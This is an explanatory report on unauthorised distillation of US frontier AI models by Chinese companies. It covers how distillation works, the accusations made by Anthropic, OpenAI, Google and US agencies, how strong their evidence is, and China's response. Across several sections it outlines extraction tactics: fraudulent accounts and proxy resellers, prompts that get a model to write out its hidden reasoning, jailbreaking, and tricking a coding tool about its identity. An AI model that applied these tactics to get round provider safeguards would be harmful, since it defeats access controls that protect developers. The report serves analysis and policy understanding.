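# AI Capability Leakage Through Model Access as a National Security Concern

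## What does it mean for AI know-how to spread through access?

AI capability leakage occurs when an AI model's capabilities spread to people whom its owner or government did not intend to have them. The obvious route is to steal the model's files. A foreign company can also question the model as a customer and train its own model on the answers, though this is slower and transfers the capabilities less completely. US developers have accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and since 2025 the US government has treated it as a national security issue.

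A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Most US companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, keep this file to themselves and sell access. Business customers usually connect through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request, and the provider's computers run the model and send back text, while the weights stay with the provider. Models read requests and write answers in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

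### How a model gets its abilities

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model works through an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet, and at every point predicts what comes next. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions.

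Post-training refines the base model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model tasks with good solutions and train it to produce similar ones. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026. Its post-training had one stage of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, work as an agent and general behaviour, according to Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

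A model can learn by imitation from anyone's good answers, but in the reward stage it has to produce its own attempts. Much of the argument about copying depends on this difference.

### Distillation, step by step

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

Suppose a developer sends the teacher a short program that averages a list of numbers, says that it sometimes crashes, and asks for a fix. The teacher returns code that checks for an empty list first, with an explanation that the original crashes on an empty list because it tries to divide by the list's length, which is zero. The developer stores the request and the answer together as one training pair. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling proprietary models, defines a distillation dataset as a long list of such pairs.

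Now the developer trains the student. Its software shows the student the request and goes through the teacher's answer token by token, checking at each position how probable the student thought the token that actually came next. The quantity to make small is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the request, *y_t* is the token at position *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gave it. Suppose the student gave the word "empty" a probability of 5%. That position adds about 3.0 to the total. If training raises the probability to 60%, it adds about 0.5. A single pair teaches the student little beyond this one repair. Thousands of pairs with different programs and different faults can teach it to look for unusual inputs before it trusts a piece of code, and that habit carries over to programs that neither model has seen.

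This procedure is cruder than the one that gave distillation its name. *KDFP* (2026), another technical paper, traces the idea to 2006, when Bucilua and colleagues used a large model to generate training data for a small classifier. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google had the student match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities. In the example, the teacher might have given "empty" 70% and "blank" 20%, and the student would learn both figures. An API customer generally sees only the word the teacher chose. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, with only the teacher's text to learn from, the 2015 formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on that text, which is the sum above. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes the stronger claim that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API.

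A customer who trains a student model on a teacher model's text also misses out on having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. The student trains only on well-begun answers, but in use it has to continue its own, and one mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses a result from robotics and imitation learning to show how these errors accumulate. In the worst case they grow with the square of the answer's length, but if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, they grow only in proportion to length. He calls this more of an analogy when applied to language models. Such correction requires the teacher's probabilities for every token the student writes, and normally requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way. Companies can arrange this within their own family of models, but an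 outsider with an API key mostly cannot.

### Four uses of a stronger model's outputs

CNAS divides what a developer can do with a stronger model's outputs into synthetic data, chains of thought, data cleaning and grading.

Synthetic data, which includes the example above, consists of tasks, scenarios and solutions that a model writes for use in training. Developers want it because the internet has a finite supply of good text, and because they can choose requests that target a particular skill. The datasets have grown fast. According to Lambert, Stanford's Alpaca dataset from 2023 has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 from 2025 has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is an increase from around 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000. Much of the increase is reasoning, because OpenThoughts 3 is a dataset for training models to reason.

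A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. It shows the student model how to reach a solution as well as what the solution is, so many US providers hide it or return only a summary. Customers have tried to get the reasoning anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, which it attributes to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Anthropic has since measured how much full reasoning helps a student model, according to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries. Both scores are from distilled models, so the gap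 shows the benefit of full reasoning over summaries but not how much distillation added in total.

Data cleaning is probably very common. A developer uses a strong model to remove duplicates, errors and junk from a large body of text it already has. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, which uses many tokens to refine a few good ones. Data cleaning also makes it hard to say what counts as distillation. Lambert's *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create examples, trains a small model on them to turn PDFs into clean text, runs that model over a large archive, and trains a third model on the result. He asks whether the third model is "distilled from GPT", and there is no agreed answer.

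A developer can use a stronger model in the reward stage to grade a student model's attempts. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little intelligence, but CNAS argues that a grader must be highly capable to judge whether the student has moved a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything. Lambert doubts that this matters much in practice. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from August 2026, he writes that graders are messy, that Chinese developers could not afford the strongest US models for the purpose, and that the cases on record involve very few samples. His point about cost seems good, since a reward run may need to grade a very large number of attempts. It applies less to a developer that buys a modest number of grades and uses them to train its own cheaper grader, and Lambert acknowledges that the samples may have been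 used to start up an internal model.

### Ordinary and unauthorised distillation

Distillation is common in the AI industry. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. CNAS adds that the image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into a smaller one, and that OpenAI sells business customers tools for distilling its models into custom ones. Academics distil commercial models in their research, largely without complaint. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, an open research model, drew on both open and closed models. A lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this to one another and, when pressed, said that xAI had "partly" done so.

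Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or its limits on access. US officials call this "adversarial distillation" and companies call such cases "distillation attacks", but "unauthorised distillation" is more neutral. The big US providers forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that gets access through fraudulent accounts violates that restriction even before it trains a model on the outputs.

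Definitions of illicit distillation differ. CNAS requires both unauthorised access and a beneficiary under the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, so its definition would exclude an American start-up that trained on Claude's answers against the rules. Anthropic's definition covers covert, industrial-scale extraction without the developer's permission, whatever the nationality of those responsible. Lambert would drop the word "distillation" and call the offence jailbreaking or abuse, arguing that the terms-of-service ban on training competing models has gone largely unenforced for years and that most start-ups and research groups have very likely ignored it at some point. In his view, the wrong lies in using false identities and tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning. This is a clearer line than the terms of service draw, but it would give a provider little basis for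 objecting to a competitor that signs up under its own name and trains on the model's ordinary answers.

### Copying a model and using one

Policy debates often conflate two kinds of leakage. The first is copying, in which a developer trains a rival model on the original model's outputs and keeps the gains after access ends. The second is direct use, in which a foreign user applies the model to a task such as finding flaws in software it wants to break into. When the provider closes the account, this user keeps whatever it has already found but can no longer use the model to find more.

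Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, covers cyber operations, some of them by suspected state-sponsored groups, separately from illicit distillation. The same skill can leak through either direct use or distillation, however. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A hacking group that uses Claude for an intrusion depends on Anthropic not noticing, but a developer that has trained the skill into its own model can keep using it even if Anthropic finds out.

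Use and copying therefore call for different remedies. Closing an account ends use through that account but does nothing about answers already collected. Imitation datasets now run to about a million prompts, by Lambert's estimate, while a single session might be enough to find one serious flaw. Limiting how much each customer can ask would therefore hinder copying much more than use.

Both look different again beside the theft of weights and beside open publication, where a developer lets anyone download them (an open-weight model).

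| Route | What the recipient ends up holding | What it still lacks | Computing power it must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Results, such as a list of flaws or a working program | The model, and any further results once access ends | Very little; the provider's machines do the work |
| Copying | A stock of answers and its own model trained on them | The original weights and probabilities, and often the hidden reasoning | Enough to train a model and then run it |
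| Theft of weights | The complete model | The data, methods and staff that produced it | Enough to run the model, and more to modify it |
| Open publication | The complete model, often with a paper on how its makers built it | Usually the training data | The same as for theft |

A thief who gets a model's weights skips the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can build on the model freely. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot take a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. A White House memorandum of April 2026 likewise says that foreign actors do not reproduce the full capabilities of US models but make similar models to sell at a lower price, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

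It is less clear how much computing power copying saves. CNAS stresses that the provider's hardware generates the data, which frees the copier's scarce chips for other work. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, says that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips. This claim makes more sense if it refers to the training that follows, since the model that answers the questions runs on the provider's hardware. The copier still has to train on the answers, and Lambert points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the student model's own attempts, which another model's text cannot replace. A copier can at least skip pre-training by starting from someone else's open-weight base model.

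Good outputs from a teacher model do not always improve the student. Lambert writes that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher made the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found in experiments that distillation helped most when training data were scarce and less as they became plentiful, because a student with enough human-annotated examples can learn much of the same material directly. A developer entering a new field should therefore gain more than one that already has a strong dataset there. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up and offers little chance of overtaking. A student can sometimes overtake its teacher, at least within one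 company. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus.

A copied skill can also spread further through open publication. CNAS notes that once a Chinese developer has trained the skill into its own model and released the weights, other developers can distil from that model freely, and the original provider cannot stop them by closing accounts. The open model may even be better to distil from, since anyone who holds the weights can read its full chain of thought. American companies also use these models. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones.

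## What have governments concluded, and on what evidence?

Since April 2025, US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of unauthorised distillation in increasingly definite terms, but have published very little of their evidence. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which own the allegedly distilled models and have money at stake. China's government rejects the accusation.

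### The first finding, on DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best US models, apparently at a fraction of the cost. That April, the US House Select Committee on China concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model by unlawful distillation. US industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had done so. The committee said DeepSeek staff used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and paid through international banking channels that hid their identities.

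The most specific evidence was a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. This is the strongest part of the case because OpenAI can see what its customers do, though nobody outside the company can check the claims.

OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. Similar phrasing is weak evidence of copying, because by 2025 the web held a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, and a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from an ordinary crawl of the internet. Similar reasoning would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from customers, but that also meant only OpenAI could make the comparison. The company added that DeepSeek was the first to deploy a model replicating its "o-series"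 of reasoning models, which could well be the result of either copying or very good research.

The committee called the distillation "unlawful", but the rule it cited was the ban in OpenAI's terms of use on training competing models. Breach of contract is a less serious accusation than theft, and later official statements have tended not to distinguish clearly between them.

### Three companies report in February 2026

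On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a memo about what DeepSeek had done since. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Reuters reported in The News that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI was more careful about the overall picture, describing its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil US models (Defense One, 2026), which leaves open how far the attempts succeeded. DeepSeek and its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

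Google published its own findings the same day, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The report's main example is a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini model. One instruction told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's own language. Google believes the senders wanted Gemini's full reasoning instead of the usual summary, so that they could reproduce it in languages other than English. Google inferred that purpose from the breadth of the questions. Its systems detected the campaign in real time, and Google says they protected the hidden reasoning.

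Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, without naming a company or a country. In the same report, it did name Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hacking groups that used Gemini to plan intrusions or write phishing messages. Toner therefore went further than Google when she told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation attacks by Chinese AI firms. Google also said that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the state hacking groups it tracks.

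Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February is the most detailed of the three. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed a share of the exchanges to each of three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it was after | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
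| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the company that Washington talks about most, accounts for about 1%.

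Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that other companies had in some cases seen the same people on their platforms. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive because Anthropic caught it in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was also sending millions of repetitive requests that matched the skills of a model it was about to launch. A business that only used Claude to write software might also switch to a better model, but it would be less likely to send requests like these.

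The totals depend on Anthropic's own judgement of which requests to count. The resellers involved deliberately mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, and one of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic published a made-up approximation of a typical prompt, but no account records that would let an outsider repeat the count. It also cannot tell from its logs what happened to the answers after they left its servers. Anthropic was well placed to count the exchanges, but its claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is an inference, and a convenient one for Anthropic, which used it to defend export controls on chips.

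None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that they mainly targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would look unremarkable for one busy programmer. The accusation therefore depends on Anthropic's evidence that the accounts were linked, which the senators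 had to take largely on trust.

### The White House memorandum

The executive branch adopted the charge on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". In passages quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

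Kratsios stated all this as fact, without qualifying it as "likely". He blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" but, as Defense One noted, named no company. Several headlines turned his statement into an accusation against China itself. A private company in Beijing that breaks Anthropic's rules would fit his description, but its conduct alone is little evidence of what the Chinese state ordered or knew.

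It is hard to tell how much the memorandum added to what the companies had already reported. Its figure of "tens of thousands" of proxy accounts is consistent with Anthropic's February count of 24,000, and its mention of jailbreaking to expose hidden information is consistent with what OpenAI and Google reported. The government may also have had intercepts or other intelligence. A day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department told US diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies in Anthropic's February post. The department may have relied on Anthropic or had separate evidence that pointed the same way, and the public record doesn't show which.

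The *Just Security* article favors government sanctions against these companies. Even so, it says that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

In a passage quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also predicted that methods of detecting and countering distillation would improve, and wrote that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should therefore have little confidence in their models. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with US companies, which makes later claims harder to trace. Because companies report suspicious accounts to the government and the government briefs companies on suspicious accounts, a single observation can be mistaken for two independent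 ones.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot said it outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Six days later Kratsios posted on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". The post, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), was much more specific than the April memorandum because it named the company accused of copying, the model copied and the resulting model.

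Kratsios did not say what the information was. When he posted, Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, which it planned to release on 27 July, so outside researchers could not have studied them. His claim could have rested on account records from Anthropic, reports from inside Moonshot or tests of K3's answers, and these would differ considerably in reliability.

Going by the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. If Moonshot had collected Fable's answers by 12 June, it had time to fine-tune a nearly finished model on them, but hardly enough to build a model of K3's size from scratch. So even if Kratsios was right, Fable's answers probably refined a model that Moonshot had already mostly built.

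Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in the same week, the White House defended open-weight models and Kratsios said that "legitimate AI distillation" plays a vital role in open innovation. The administration therefore objected to how Moonshot got Fable's outputs and what it did with them. That makes evidence of access more important, but Kratsios published none.

### The September advisory

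The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation released on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting no later than the end of 2024. They gained access to the models partly through "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests from customers the US providers do not serve.

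For each company, the agencies list source models and the skills taken from them. They say Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, repeating the July accusation, and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2. They say Alibaba took software engineering and customer service skills in late 2025, and StepFun used outputs from Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. They also say MiniMax distilled reasoning and coding for its M2 model, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and check its own software, and at one point tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies do not distinguish the copying from the use of Claude Code for software work, which is direct use of the kind that thousands of American firms pay for.

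The agencies state the extraction as fact but say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. If the agencies meant it in that sense, they thought there was a fair chance that Beijing did not know. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction or funding. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies seven months earlier, so it would have been odd if Chinese officials had not at least heard of the practice by September. The agencies presumably meant that Beijing knew more than the newspapers had reported, and knew it earlier, but they did not say so.

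They do not explain how they know what each company did. According to ExecutiveGov, the rest of the advisory is a guide for defenders that lists warning signs and tactics, maps the tactics to a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and recommends countermeasures. This may help a provider spot the next campaign, but it is much less useful for judging whether StepFun trained on GPT-5.

The advisory contains more than the companies had published by then. It names StepFun, which they had not, and its claims about Alibaba concern late 2025, whereas Anthropic's public accusation concerned the spring of 2026. Its lists also include several models from Elon Musk's company xAI. The agencies may have drawn on their own intelligence or on private reports from the US companies, and they do not distinguish between the two. The advisory probably deserves more weight than a company's press release,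 since three agencies put their names to it, but less than evidence that outsiders could inspect.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the outputs, but not how much the outputs improved their models. In April, Toner had told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers could follow so closely, and that public information could not establish how large its role was. The agencies may have information that she did not, but they have not disclosed it.

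They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. The figure did mislead many people, but the DeepSeek paper it comes from states plainly that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

### Do the dates in the advisory fit?

The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve named US models to train R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. This claim is inconsistent with the models' release dates.

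| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any OpenAI product names. They probably mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the smaller versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

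GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled them in the stated period unless it had access before release, which nobody has suggested. Nearly all the listed models also came out too late to have been distilled for the original R1. Of the models whose names are clear, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when R1 came out.

The agencies most likely merged several campaigns into one list. DeepSeek kept reusing its model names, updating R1 in May 2025 and releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 towards the end of the year. If "R1 and V3" means the whole families, each US model on the list could have contributed to some version, and the only error is that the end date is several months too early. The agencies may instead have worked from records that list model names but not the dates when DeepSeek used them. Either way, this looks like careless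 drafting and is no reason to think that DeepSeek did no distilling.

It does matter for the original dispute, though, because R1's release in January 2025 persuaded many people in Washington that DeepSeek must have copied, and the advisory contains almost nothing about that release. The list omits o1, the first of the o-series reasoning models that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek had replicated. That is odd, because o1 is the obvious candidate for a model DeepSeek might have copied. The agencies may have had no evidence about o1, or may have left it out for another reason.

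The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The dates would fit later versions in the M2 series.

The list for Moonshot includes the open-weight model GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released it in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, modify and sell it and doesn't ban using it to train competitors. Moonshot could run it on its own machines without an account, a proxy or anyone's permission, so nothing it did with the model was unauthorised distillation. The agencies seem to have listed every US model they found in Moonshot's development work, whether or not its use broke a rule, so the length of these lists is a poor guide to how much wrongdoing occurred. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been of little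 use to a Chinese developer in 2025.

These mistakes do not affect the entries that matter most for current policy, such as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, where the dates are consistent. But the agencies ask readers to trust their conclusions while withholding the evidence, and several of the details that readers can check against public facts are wrong.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. This is a weaker claim than the agencies' "critical core", but a stronger one than anything Toner told the Senate.

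During their seven-month inquiry, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records. These are good sources on why American businesses adopt Chinese models, the inquiry's main subject, but the companies are in no position to know how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained those models.

The committees had other sources on extraction. They consulted US frontier developers, received classified briefings and drew on the September advisory, and their report has a classified annex. The chairmen's foreword cites "federal investigations" for the claim that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The public part of the finding therefore adds little independent support for the advisory. Members who read the annex may have better evidence for the finding, but the public can't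 assess that evidence.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters has found evidence that is independent of both the US government and the companies making the accusations. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and published the results on 17 November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In these documents, Chinese researchers describe how they used outputs from American models.

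In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Chinese researchers were therefore collecting answers from o1 two months before DeepSeek released R1, which shows that DeepSeek could have done the same, but not that it did. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

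An Alibaba paper from April 2025 describes work closer to the alleged conduct. The researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters.

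A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers short of computing power because they can keep an American model's answer to one expensive question and reuse it for training. Reuters found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with software to automate the collection and specialist workers to prepare the material.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence work, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

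This evidence is easy to check and makes a blanket denial hard to sustain, but it concerns activity on a much smaller scale than the alleged campaigns. The Shanghai dataset has 10,750 examples, while Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. The developers in these documents also published their methods, whereas the campaigns allegedly hid behind thousands of false accounts. The Reuters documents show that Chinese developers routinely train on the outputs of American models, but the evidence for the covert campaigns still comes from the US companies and agencies.

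According to Reuters, Chinese government papers encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct anyone to distil American models. The main example is a policy that eight government agencies issued in January 2026, available in English as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads. A government that promotes distillation in general may not need to give instructions when its companies already have good reason to distil the best models they can reach. This fits "likely awareness" by Beijing quite well, but does not support the idea of a state-run campaign.

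### China's answer

China's foreign ministry called the April memorandum's account "slander", according to 4o4-ai, a website summarising an Ars Technica report. The Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length after the Kimi K3 accusation, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Its spokesperson said that the US actions "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing", and amount to a double standard. CSET reads this as a flat rejection of the idea that Chinese companies distilled US models, which is a little broader than what the ministry said.

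The spokesperson argued that Chinese models appear too soon after their US rivals for copying to explain them, and that some already lead the world. The first argument depends on the method of copying, because a few weeks is too short to create a large model from a rival's answers but can be long enough to fine-tune one. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because distillation is much better for catching up with a rival than for overtaking it.

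The charge of a double standard rests on the claim that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Some have, including Nvidia for its Nemotron models. But a company that downloads an open-weight model and trains on its outputs is generally using something the developer chose to give away. The ministry did not allege that US companies had used false accounts to access Chinese models that were closed to them, which would be a fairer comparison.

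In private, Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible. US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. The same official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

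### Other governments

The US government has been trying to persuade other countries of its position. In its cable, the State Department asked diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" with foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar. If a foreign government endorsed the US position based on such a briefing, that would show diplomatic support but not provide a second source of evidence. An investigation by an ally with its own access to cloud companies or resellers would be much stronger evidence, particularly since some of the networks involved operate outside both China and the United States.

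Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' use of China's most advanced models, according to the chairmen's foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, which gives no details. Such a restriction could cover future models and those that Chinese companies run on their own servers, but Beijing could not recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

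## Why do officials call this a security problem and not only a commercial one?

When a customer breaks a software company's terms, the company normally closes the account or sues, and the government does not get involved. US officials and the think tanks that advise them give five reasons for treating distillation by Chinese companies as a national security problem. Most of these reasons depend on how much capability distillation transfers, and nobody has measured that well.

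### Distillation weakens the chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from computing already done on American machines. It gets a better model out of the chips it has, so the controls protect less of the American lead. Joe Khawam, who argues for sanctions in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, thinks distillation undercuts the American advantage in computing capacity. He cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

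Anthropic's position makes this harder to argue. In its February disclosure, Anthropic wrote that distillation undermines the chip controls, but also that the controls limit distillation, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Both can be true if distillation lets developers get more out of each chip but doesn't remove the need for chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes roughly this view, describing distillation as "partially circumventing" the controls. But on this view, tighter chip controls are as natural a response as tighter control of accounts.

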